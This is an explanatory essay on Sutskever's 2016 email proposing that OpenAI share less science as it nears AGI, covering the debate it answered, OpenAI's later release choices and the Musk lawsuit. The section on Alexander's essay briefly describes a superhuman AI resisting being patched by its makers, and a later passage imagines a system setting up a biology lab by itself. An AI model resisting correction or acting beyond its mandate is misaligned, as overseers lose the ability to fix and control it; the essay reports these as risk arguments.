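# Ilya Sutskever's 2016 email on OpenAI becoming less open as AI approaches

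## What the email said and what it was answering, January 2016

On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director of the AI laboratory OpenAI, emailed three of the people who had launched it with him: Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. He wrote that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to building AI. He said the word "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that OpenAI could keep the science to itself. Musk answered "Yup". The exchange stayed private until March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) published it in response to a lawsuit from Musk. Lawyers put it before a jury in 2026.

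OpenAI was three weeks old when Sutskever wrote the email. OpenAI (2015) had introduced itself on 11 December as a nonprofit research company that aimed to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to earn a financial return. Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, were its co-chairs, and Brockman was its chief technology officer. Donors had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

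### The promises of December 2015

OpenAI's public commitments to openness varied in strength. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, which left the choice to the researchers. It also said that it would share any patents with the world.

Copies of the announcement differ in their wording on who should have AI. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. That copy says AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own site, the phrase now ends at "as possible". The blogger Scott Alexander (2015) quoted the shorter form in *Should AI Be Open?* on 17 December, so OpenAI may have cut "safely" within a week, or Alexander may have trimmed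 the quotation.

The legal text was more guarded. OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation, the document that created the nonprofit and set out its purposes, in Delaware on 8 December 2015, and attached a copy to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator. The specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", open source being software that anyone may use, inspect and change. Both "seek to" and "when applicable" leave room for withholding, and the certificate contains no test of when open sourcing applies. (A different wording, without the words "open source", circulates under the same date in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026); it evidently comes from a later version.)

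The press reported a simpler version, and Fortune (2015) wrote that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. Musk and Altman encouraged that reading in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander quotes at length. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence and said it would then be "open source and useable by everyone."

The founders' reason for openness was safety. Musk thought many AIs would be better than a few. Levy asked whether openness would hand power to a Dr. Evil, and Altman replied that in human society most people are good and together they contain the bad ones. By this reasoning, many AIs would restrain an occasional bad actor, but nothing could counter a single, vastly stronger AI that went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. The rival the founders had in mind was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to trial exhibits that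 The Verge describes, Musk had proposed naming the new organisation "Freemind" in November 2015, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

### Fifty-nine minutes on 2 January

A message from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, prompted Sutskever's email. Hassabis wrote to Musk at 10:12 Central time, 8:12 in California, under the subject "congrats on the falcon 9". After congratulating Musk on landing the rocket, he brought up the interviews that Musk, Altman and others had been giving. He wrote that open sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem, and that there were many good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's essay for the more obvious arguments and asked to hear Musk's counter-arguments.

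OpenAI masked the sender's name when it released the thread in 2024, as a transcription by the GitHub user sdan (2024) shows. The trial exhibits identify the sender as Demis Hassabis. The Verge names him in its description of exhibit 516, and Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) prints the message with his name in the header and at the foot. Hassabis had competing interests in the matter, since a rival that gave everything away would erode whatever lead DeepMind had but would also give DeepMind free research.

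Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman at 8:18 without comment. Sutskever replied to the other three at 9:06 (11:06 in the trial copy, which uses Central time). Musk answered "Yup" at 9:11 California time (17:11:18 UTC), about five minutes after Sutskever's two-paragraph email and 59 minutes after Hassabis's. The thread in the exhibit ends there, with no reply to Hassabis.

### The essay Hassabis linked

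Alexander begins with a parable in which a group of powerful people in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from Ford Model T parts, and they post the instructions to every household. A builder who makes a mistake blows up a hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres are gone. Alexander thought OpenAI's founders were making the same error by worrying about who would use a superhuman AI while assuming that somebody could use it.

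He imagined two researchers in a race instead of Dr. Evil. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral wants only to finish first. Skipping the tests is quicker, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, and the only hope is that the best researchers all join Dr. Good and give him a lead. If the design is published, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world determines how fast everyone moves.

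The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is a hard takeoff, a very fast jump from AI at or well below human level to AI far beyond it. Alexander supported this with an analogy from evolution, which took some twenty million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from there to people with nuclear weapons. Once researchers have a few basic principles, he suggested, the rest may be a matter of adding neurons. The second assumption is that AI is hard to control. Programs rarely work as intended on the first try. Google can patch its maps if they direct a driver over a cliff, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist being patched. If the jump is fast, researchers have to do all their testing while the system is still weak, and open release leaves no time for it.

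Alexander conceded that the founders had a case if these assumptions were wrong. If AI improves slowly, there will be many systems of about equal strength, the worry becomes who controls them, and "it is here that OpenAI's model makes the most sense". He still thought the benefit was too small to justify the risk, because governments can break up monopolies and the rich having better software is a far smaller harm than extinction. In the December 2015 copy, he wrote that he thought AI progress would be fast and dangerous, but in the text now on his site he only asks what would follow if that were true.

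### Sutskever's reply, claim by claim

Sutskever began by summarizing the essay, which he said was about a hard takeoff. If one occurs, and if "a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one", then open sourcing everything is dangerous, because an "unscrupulous" person with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" could use the published work to build an unsafe AI that takes off.

Both conditions are Alexander's. Sutskever reported them without affirming or disputing them or saying how likely they were. But he changed the villain. Alexander's Dr. Amoral is merely careless and has access to a supercomputer, while Sutskever's villain is unscrupulous and has an overwhelming amount of hardware. This change reduces the group who could misuse a published method from everyone who can download it to a few large companies and governments.

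The next sentence is Sutskever's own, and it has no "if" in it. As OpenAI gets closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". By "building AI" he must have meant something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, because OpenAI was already building AI of the ordinary kind. The step from a conditional premise to an unconditional conclusion leaves a gap, though one that a little arithmetic can fill. Let *p* be the chance that both of Alexander's conditions hold, *c* the harm that a release would then do, and *b* the good that the release does otherwise. Withholding makes sense once

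*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *b*.

The inequality can hold even if the chance *p* is small, as long as *c* is large enough, and *c* grows as the published work gets closer to a complete recipe. On this reading, Sutskever only had to take a hard takeoff seriously, without necessarily believing it would happen. But in the email he did not estimate any of the three quantities or argue that the inequality would ever hold.

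Then comes the definition. The "Open" in the name means that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI" after someone has built it, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". This fits the goal in the launch announcement, which is about benefit to humanity. It does not fit what Altman had told Levy a few weeks earlier, that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. The two men were talking about different things that a laboratory can share:

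| What a laboratory shares | What outsiders can then do | What OpenAI or its founders had said by January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Science: methods and results | Repeat and extend the work, given skill and hardware | Researchers "strongly encouraged to publish" |
| Code | Run, inspect and change the software | The corporation will "seek to open source technology" |
| Weights: a trained model's numerical parameters | Run the finished model without paying to train it | No separate promise |
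| Access to a working system | Use it on terms the owner sets and can withdraw | Altman: "useable by everyone" |
| Benefits | Gain from AI without handling the technology | The goal is to benefit humanity as a whole |

Sutskever kept the commitment to share the benefits of AI but gave up the commitment to share the science. He did not mention weights or access, and he mentioned code only when restating the danger of open sourcing everything. A laboratory could therefore satisfy his definition of openness by selling access to a secret system, or by keeping the system to itself and giving away the proceeds.

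Sutskever made his last claim in a parenthesis, writing that it was "definitely the right strategy" to share everything for now, and perhaps for some years, because openness helped OpenAI recruit. He gave no other reason for sharing. He may have had others that he left out of a two-paragraph email to colleagues, but recruitment was plainly on the founders' minds. According to The Verge, Musk had told Altman while drafting the launch text in December that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

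The parenthesis is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's application for US tax exemption, filed on 1 September 2016. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* quotes the application as calling the regular sharing of research "central to the mission of OpenAI". OpenAI also said in the application that it would share its software under open source licences. Sutskever's schedule allowed for sharing freely in 2016, but sharing was not central to the mission if its purpose was to attract staff and the mission would continue after it ended.

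### If takeoff is slow, or secrecy concentrates power

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016), was the fullest contemporary examination of this reasoning. Bostrom, who thanked Hassabis among others for comments, explains the recruitment motive in economic terms. Able young researchers want to publish because publishing shows their skill to future employers, so a laboratory that wants to hire them has reason to be open whether or not it cares about the public.

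He also gives a better argument for Sutskever's timetable than Sutskever did. If dangerous AI is still far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today will have spread by the time it matters, so early openness does little harm. Openness near the end is much more harmful, because laboratories that share algorithms and code differ only in computing power and data, which makes the race closer. Suppose that a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system works. A laboratory with a year's lead could wait for it and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken. A laboratory with a small lead could also lose it by adopting any safeguard that makes the AI slower or weaker.

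The race Bostrom describes doesn't require a hard takeoff, so Sutskever's conclusion may hold in a slow one despite Alexander's concession. The concession would seem to count against it because many comparable systems could check one another and nobody would need to hide anything. But the race requires only that safety measures take time or reduce performance, and that the winner gain enough influence over the future for the lead to be worth fighting over. A gradual takeoff weakens the second condition without necessarily removing it. Bostrom also doubts that having many AIs is safe in itself. Systems built from the same public code may share the same flaw, and having many competing humans did little to protect the other hominid species.

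The harder objection is that secrecy could concentrate power. Bostrom accepts that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, but adds that if only one final insight remains to be found, open research could let a small group find it and take control of the future. The risk from secrecy also grows as AI gets closer. Including it on the right-hand side of the inequality above means that both sides rise together, so the approach of AI no longer settles whether to be less open. Whether Sutskever's plan works depends on which side rises faster. He did not discuss this question, although the founders created OpenAI in large part because they feared a single dominant laboratory.

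Bostrom identifies a further difficulty with opening first and closing later. One of the main attractions of openness is that it commits the developer to sharing, and rivals who trust that they will share in the gains have less reason to rush. A laboratory that reserves the right to close loses this advantage because its openness, he writes, "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". The same difficulty applies to Sutskever's definition of "Open", which replaces a practice that outsiders can observe with a promise about benefits that they can check only after the AI exists.

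Bostrom called his conclusions tentative. He thought the tighter race was a serious argument against open science and code from the standpoint of existential risk, but he also gave weight to outside experts, who may see dangers that a laboratory's own staff overlook. Others wanted more openness than Bostrom did. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) answered Alexander by calling for public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported disagreement within the AI safety community and thought the fear of concentrated power was justified.

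### Gaps in the email

Sutskever didn't specify when OpenAI should become less open. "Closer" could mean a capability, a date or a lead over competitors, so a later reader couldn't use the email to determine whether the time had come. He also didn't distinguish between kinds of science. Bostrom thought it "unambiguously good" to share safety techniques, provided that they reveal little else, whereas Sutskever's permission to withhold science covers safety research too.

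He did not say who would decide, either. Alexander had ended his essay hoping that OpenAI had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly", and the founders had discussed one. In October 2015 Altman proposed a safety board, with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" before the release of anything dangerous. In November he wanted bylaws that would require the board of directors to consent to such releases. Both proposals are among the exhibits The Verge lists. The bylaws that OpenAI sent to California in 2017 have articles on directors, committees and grants, but none on releasing technology.

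Sutskever specified only that the benefits were for "everyone". Free products, cash payments and cheaper medicine would all qualify, and he did not mention any way to make OpenAI deliver them. Bostrom suggests arrangements that would give rival developers a stake in each other's success, such as owning stock in each other and formally pledging to collaborate.

The email also contains nothing about whether OpenAI should remain a nonprofit. That question is separate from openness, since both nonprofits and companies can keep their research secret or publish it. The founders discussed the question in other messages. Musk had suggested in November 2015 that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would "probably" be a better structure, and in May 2016 Brockman told him that OpenAI had no objection to proprietary AI and "may even generate revenue" itself one day.

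## What OpenAI shared and withheld, 2016 to 2026

For about two years after the email, OpenAI shared most of its work, as Sutskever had recommended for the short term. In April 2016 it released Gym, a free software toolkit of games and simulated tasks for training and comparing programs that learn by trial and error. It also published papers and reference code for the main learning methods. In August 2017 OpenAI told California's charity regulator that it wanted to "openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". These releases hardly tested Sutskever's forecast, because Gym was a research tool and giving it away made OpenAI better known to the people it hoped to hire.

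### The Charter, 2018

The forecast became public policy on 9 April 2018, when OpenAI issued its Charter, a short statement of principles. OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its AI research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It said it had refined the Charter's strategy over the previous two years, a period that began around the time of the email. Unlike the email, the Charter made an exception for safety, policy and standards research, which OpenAI expected would become more important to share.

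The security concern dated back to at least mid-2017, when Musk warned his co-founders that China would "do whatever it takes to obtain" what OpenAI developed, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). But OpenAI also had commercial plans when it wrote the publishing sentence, which contains nothing about them. A federal judge recounted the history in the January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026, FindLaw copy). In March 2018, Altman told Microsoft that OpenAI intended to launch a commercial venture in AI training hardware and services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether the big donors knew, and couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

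### GPT-2 and the Microsoft contract, 2019

OpenAI first acted on the Charter's sentence in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model (a program trained to predict the next word in a text) that wrote more fluently than any before it. OpenAI published a paper on the method and a much smaller version of the model, but held back the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use them for fake news, impersonation and spam. It cited the Charter and called the decision an experiment. Over the next nine months it released larger versions one at a time, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

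By then the delay had lost much of its effect. In August, two recent Brown University graduates had built their own full-sized version without OpenAI's weights, using the published description and about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had acquired a contractual reason to withhold a model. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit subsidiary. According to the order, an accompanying contract gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make the model open source even if it judged the release safe.

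### A new certificate and a paid GPT-3, 2020

When OpenAI signed that contract, its certificate of incorporation still contained the open-source clause, which allowed exceptions. Musk had accepted that there would be some when he agreed with Altman in June 2015 to keep discussing "what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". OpenAI removed the clause in the spring of 2020. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, dates the amended certificate to 23 April 2020. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent to California's attorney general, quotes both versions.

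| | Certificate of December 2015 | Amended certificate of April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific purpose | Fund research, development and distribution of AI technology | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
| What happens to the technology | OpenAI will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | OpenAI will "seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable" |
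| Safety | No mention | OpenAI may support efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology" |

The new clause permits OpenAI to sell access to its technology, since that is a way of distributing it. The old clause at least discouraged this. The change also brings OpenAI's legal purpose close to Sutskever's definition of "Open". Musk had no say in the change because the bylaws OpenAI filed in 2017 had directors vote on amendments to the certificate, and he had left the board in February 2018.

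KTVU's *Live updates* is unclear about when OpenAI amended its certification. Its summary of the May 2026 closing arguments includes the sentence "Altman said in 2022 OpenAI publicly amended its certification", which could mean either that Altman was speaking in 2022 or that the amendment happened then. The filing settles the date, since the open-source wording was already gone in April 2020. KTVU gives a reason for the amendment, that openness would speed up competitors.

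The petitioners also argued that OpenAI made the change to maximise profits, though they accepted that there was reason for concern about open source AI. The timing is consistent with a commercial motive, since the change came nine months after the Microsoft contract and seven weeks before OpenAI put its next model on the market. It is also consistent with lawyers updating an old document to match the 2018 Charter. Neither certificate includes the board's reasons.

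Official descriptions of the mission changed in the same way. The software developer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax returns and found that by 2021 OpenAI had replaced its aim to "help the world build safe AI technology" with one to develop and deploy the technology itself. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general used the phrase "safe development and distribution" to describe the mission (Delaware News, 2025).

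GPT-3, the model that followed the amendment, was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. OpenAI published a long paper on how it had built the model, but from June 2020 outsiders could use GPT-3 only through an interface on OpenAI's computers, and it soon began charging for access. OpenAI said that revenue would pay for research, that few users could afford to run so large a model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who abused the service, which it could not do after releasing the weights. GPT-3 was expensive, and by OpenAI's own count it needed over 17,000 times the computing power of the first GPT model of 2018. When Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September, Musk wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open".

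By the email's argument, OpenAI should have withheld its methods before its weights, but in 2020 it published GPT-3's method and withheld the weights. The villain in the email has an overwhelming amount of hardware, so he could train his own model if he knew the method. Free weights mainly help people without such hardware, who are also the people most likely to pay for access. Sutskever could reply that the paper was harmless because GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI. But then the risk of a hard takeoff doesn't explain withholding the weights either, which leaves everyday misuse and money as the reasons.

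### Altman's case for giving a model away, 2022

On 1 October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board about its open source strategy. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) quotes part of it. Altman wanted to build a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had released a popular image generator, along with its weights, that August. Altman thought such a release would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

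A new laboratory's first product will probably be weaker than the market leader's. If the leader gives away something as good as the newcomer's product, the newcomer has nothing to sell, and investors can see that in advance. The leader loses little, because its income comes from stronger models that it keeps proprietary. GPT-3 was over two years old by then, and OpenAI had finished training its successor, GPT-4, in August.

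Altman's proposal matters because it shows that a well-timed release can protect a lead, as secrecy can, so neither is good evidence of what a laboratory cares about. The plan could also be defended on safety grounds, since fewer laboratories might mean a less frantic race, but Altman doesn't make that argument in the passage Willison quotes. OpenAI released no such model for nearly three years, though it did release the weights of Whisper, a speech recognition system, in September 2022.

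### GPT-4 and Sutskever's two phases, 2023

In March 2023, OpenAI withheld the science behind GPT-4 as well. The GPT-4 technical report had nearly a hundred pages of test results and risk assessments, but no details about the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", and said it would give further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing these against the scientific value of openness. It released its software for evaluating models at the same time.

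Sutskever, by then chief scientist, explained the decision to James Vincent of The Verge the next day. Of OpenAI's earlier openness he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if AGI was going to be unbelievably potent, open sourcing it was a bad idea, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. It is odd that he described this as a change of mind, because he had expressed much the same view in his January 2016 email, while also calling sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for the time being. Perhaps by "we" he meant OpenAI and its public position. The email was still private, so Vincent's readers could not compare it with his new explanation.

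Sutskever was more candid that the immediate motive was mainly competition. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to build, and many companies wanted to build something similar. Safety was "not yet as salient" a reason, though he expected that to change.

He went further at Stanford in April, in a talk excerpted in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He said the case for open source was that it prevents a concentration of power in the hands of those who build AI, a consideration the email had left out. His concern was a future system that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, doing the paperwork, renting the space and hiring the technicians. He called open sourcing "a great thing" at low levels of capability, but said it would become "obviously irresponsible" at some higher level, which people could debate. The interviewer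 asked whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or because it needed Microsoft's money. Sutskever answered that capability was "still not that high", that the field was in its "competitive phase", and that safety would become the driver later.

The threshold is clearer than anything in the email, but it doesn't resolve the conflict Sutskever had just described. The danger of concentrated power also rises with capability, and he still did not explain why the danger of release should grow faster. In the full talk, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he went on to say that OpenAI should preferably remain a nonprofit until its mission was complete, but that computing cost too much for donations to cover. His solution was the cap on investors' returns, which made a stake in OpenAI more like a bond that the company eventually pays off. The cap limits how much money investors take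 out but does not spread control of the technology.

### Sutskever's new company and OpenAI's return to open weights

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. The company planned to release no product until it had built a safe system far beyond human ability. This was less open than anything he had proposed in 2016, since the public would not even have access to its systems in the meantime.

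He softened that position in November 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on AI being "deployed incrementally and in advance", because people find it hard to grasp the power of systems they have not seen. He had changed his view on access to AI but not on sharing the science. When Patel asked how a machine might learn as reliably as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but lived in a world where "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

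OpenAI had meanwhile gone back to releasing open-weight language models, which Sutskever did not foresee in his email. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released the weights of a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best. Eleven days later Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, adding that not all of his colleagues agreed. On 5 August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, a pair called gpt-oss that anyone could run and modify. It withheld the training data and much of the method. OpenAI said the models would help organisations that could not afford or adapt closed ones, and would spread AI built in the United States on democratic values.

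OpenAI also treated the release as irreversible. Before publishing the weights, it trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and concluded that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk. Sutskever's 2023 threshold calls for this kind of safety test. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was stronger, and did not release its weights. So OpenAI became more open as it got closer to AGI, but only with models weaker than its best.

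OpenAI launched the GPT-5.6 family of models in July 2026, as Willison reported, and again withheld the weights. It also let people use its chatbot, ChatGPT, for free, which is about as close as it has come to the email's formula of sharing the benefits of AI but not the science. Sutskever did not say in the email who would decide what was safe to release. OpenAI assigned that decision in its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, under which an internal group reviews the evidence on a model's dangers, the company's leaders decide, and the board can overrule them.

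### Safety or competition

Competition explains more of this record than safety does, at least up to 2023. The best evidence comes from Sutskever, who put competition first twice that spring, when safety would have been the more flattering answer. The Microsoft contract and the pattern of what OpenAI withheld in 2020 also support this explanation. GPT-2 is the main exception. OpenAI had no product to protect in February 2019, and it released the full model once its fears of spam and fake news had not come true. A company guarding a commercial asset would have had little reason to do that. OpenAI did not cite a hard takeoff as its reason for withholding GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-4. Sutskever had correctly predicted that OpenAI would become less open, but the reason in his email had played little part up to that point.

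The two motives are hard to separate completely. In Bostrom's account of the race, a lead gives a careful laboratory time to test, so protecting the lead can itself be a safety measure. A laboratory could excuse any secrecy this way, though, and the excuse is only valid if it uses its lead to be cautious. OpenAI did so with GPT-4, which it tested and adjusted for about seven months after training ended. But Hedley and colleagues cite an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had slashed the time it spent on safety testing.

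### How much time secrecy bought

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that models with downloadable weights trailed the most capable models by only about three months on average. If withholding works, they should stay much further behind closed models than that.

Some earlier OpenAI models took longer to match. GPT-3's method was public, but nearly two years passed before Meta offered researchers a comparable model in May 2022. OpenAI kept GPT-4's method secret, and Meta released the weights of a roughly equal model about sixteen months later. The field gained far more money and chips over those years, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of secrecy, but it suggests that secrecy slowed competitors less than the cost of training had.

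A three-month lead is short compared with the six months it takes to design and test a safety mechanism in Bostrom's example. If a closed laboratory paused for six months, freely downloadable models would overtake its released models. The three-month estimate leaves out the stronger models that laboratories keep in-house, so the real lead is probably longer.

Selling access to a model also makes secrecy less effective. A rival can question a closed model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. When a laboratory lets everyone use its AI, as Sutskever's definition of "Open" allowed, competitors can therefore do without some of the science it withholds.

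## How OpenAI published the email in 2024 and what readers took it to prove

### What Musk said OpenAI had promised

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a San Francisco state court on 29 February 2024. The 2016 email was still private, and his complaint does not mention it. His case rested on a "Founding Agreement" that he said he had reached with Altman and Brockman in 2015. As Musk (2024) described it in *Complaint*, OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity. It would also be open source, making exceptions only for "countervailing safety considerations", and would not hide its work "for proprietary commercial reasons".

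This is narrower than a promise to publish everything. Musk allowed OpenAI to keep secrets for safety, but not for profit. He said OpenAI had broken the agreement with GPT-4 by withholding its architecture, hardware, training method and training compute, and by charging for access. Even on Musk's terms, whether that was a breach depended on OpenAI's reasons, and the complaint gives little evidence of them. In it, Musk alleges that the secrecy was "primarily driven by commercial considerations, not safety", but only "on information and belief", meaning that he believes it without direct knowledge. He argues that Microsoft stood to make a fortune from GPT-4 and could not have done so if OpenAI had given the model away. Sutskever's statement to The Verge in March 2023 that competition was a more pressing reason than safety would have been better evidence.

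Musk pieced together the "Founding Agreement" from the certificate of incorporation and some emails; nobody had signed a document by that name. He relied chiefly on an email of 24 June 2015 in which Altman proposed a laboratory whose technology would belong to a foundation and serve "the good of the world". Musk had replied "Agree on all". The complaint quotes this exchange twice but omits Altman's suggestion that they keep discussing what to open source. Neither the certificate nor the passages Musk quoted distinguish between secrecy for safety and secrecy for profit. The closest they come is the certificate's statement that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person".

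The complaint dates the breach to 2023, although OpenAI had kept GPT-3's weights to itself and licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft in 2020. Musk excused GPT-3 because OpenAI had published a detailed paper, "enabling the community to create similar models themselves". By this standard, a laboratory is open if it shares the science, which Sutskever had told Musk OpenAI could stop doing.

### OpenAI's post of 5 March

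*OpenAI ‘categorically disagrees’ with Elon Musk’s lawsuit against it* (Metz, 2024) reported on 1 March that the company rejected the suit and suggested Musk had regrets. Four days later OpenAI published a fuller answer, with old emails in the notes. Most of the post is about money. OpenAI wrote that its founders had realised in 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, and that Musk had agreed they needed a for-profit company. He had wanted to own a majority of it, control the board initially and be chief executive, and had later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla.

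The post deals with openness in one short paragraph. It begins with "Elon understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI", then quotes Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup".

The listed authors were Brockman, Sutskever, John Schulman, Altman, Wojciech Zaremba and OpenAI itself. Sutskever's name stood out because he was one of the directors who had fired Altman the previous November, and he had lost his board seat when Altman returned within days. By putting his name to the post, he endorsed OpenAI's use of his email against Musk. The post doesn't explain what he had meant by the email, though he was the one author who could have done so.

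The post's notes give more of the email than its body does. A transcription that sdan (2024) posted the next day has both of Sutskever's paragraphs in full. The body quotes only part of the second paragraph, stopping at "not share the science..." It leaves out the first paragraph, about a hard takeoff, and the parenthesis in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for recruitment for the time being.

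Cutting the parenthesis helped OpenAI, because the missing words show that in early 2016 its research director favoured sharing everything, at least for a while, and gave an unflattering reason for it. The omission of the first paragraph is harder to explain as spin, because that paragraph gave safety as the reason for secrecy, which is the most respectable reason and the one Musk accepted in his complaint. Still, without that paragraph, Sutskever seems to permit withholding the science for any reason at all. OpenAI did mark its cut with an ellipsis and print the rest below, and reporters found it easily. VentureBeat quoted the parenthesis in its list of revealing details from the emails.

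OpenAI's summary of the email also did not fit the lawsuit well. Musk was complaining about GPT-4, and on 6 March OpenAI's lawyers denied in *Defendants’ Application for Complex Designation* (2024) that GPT-4 was AGI. If GPT-4 was not AGI, an understanding that OpenAI need not open source AGI would not by itself excuse withholding GPT-4. Sutskever's own sentence supports OpenAI better than the summary does, because he expected the company to become less open on the way to AGI.

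### Musk knew and agreed

There is good evidence for OpenAI's reading. Musk had come up with the name "OpenAI", as he notes in his complaint, so his agreement about what "Open" meant counts for more than another founder's would. Sutskever emailed him the definition, copying Altman and Brockman, and Musk accepted it within minutes. Musk then kept donating, giving more than $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017 by the complaint's figures. Because he gave most of his money after hearing in January 2016 that the laboratory might stop sharing its science, he can't easily claim that he gave it in return for a promise to share.

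Musk's "Yup" in reply to the email is a strong answer to a demand for total openness, but a much weaker one to his allegation that OpenAI kept GPT-4 secret to make money. The agreement Musk alleged was not quite a promise of total openness, because it had an exception for safety. OpenAI left out that exception in its 6 March filing, which described the agreement as a promise that it "would release all its AI publicly". The press simplified the claim in the same way, with Fortune (2024) writing that Musk wanted OpenAI to continue to publish all of its research. Musk had encouraged this himself by requesting an order that would have required OpenAI to keep making its research and technology available to the public, without repeating the exception.

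### Musk's replies and the release of Grok

Musk answered on X the day after the post. "Change your name to ClosedAI and I will drop the lawsuit," he wrote, and then, as NDTV reported, "OpenAI needs to stop living a lie." He also posted an edited picture of Altman wearing a guest badge with the proposed name on it. Taken literally, the offer would have given up everything he was suing for, since a renamed OpenAI could have kept GPT-4 secret and kept its licence with Microsoft. It was probably a joke, but Musk testified in 2026 that he had told Altman in 2020 that OpenAI looked hypocritical and should at least change its name.

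The joke contains a serious argument. The public took "open" to mean open source, whatever the founders told one another in private, and OpenAI kept benefiting from the word after it stopped publishing its best work. But Musk was badly placed to make that argument. In a post quoted by Fortune (2023), he said OpenAI was created as open source, "which is why I named it 'Open' AI", yet the email shows him accepting a different meaning three weeks after the launch. OpenAI has had trouble with the name too. The judge in the later federal case warned the company not to take inconsistent positions on whether the name referred to open source, according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle* (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026).

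Musk's lawyers had filed a better answer before OpenAI published the email. If the Founding Agreement always allowed secrecy for safety, an email about the dangers of a hard takeoff is consistent with it. Musk could reply "Yup" to that email and still object when OpenAI closed a model for commercial reasons.

On 17 March Musk's own AI company, xAI, released the weights and architecture of Grok-1, a language model with 314 billion parameters, under a licence that let anyone use and modify it. xAI released the raw model from a training run that had ended the previous October, before it was adjusted to work as a chatbot, and kept the training data private. Musk could now cite the release as an example of openness, less than three weeks after he had sued OpenAI. xAI gave up little by releasing the model, because Grok was weaker than GPT-4 and few people would have paid for the raw version. When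 OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk in 2026 whether xAI had made its advanced versions of Grok open source, he answered "No, but it will", as Lopatto and Robertson reported. His answer suggests that xAI was doing much the same as OpenAI, which released open-weight models in 2025 but kept its most advanced models closed.

### Openness as a recruiting device

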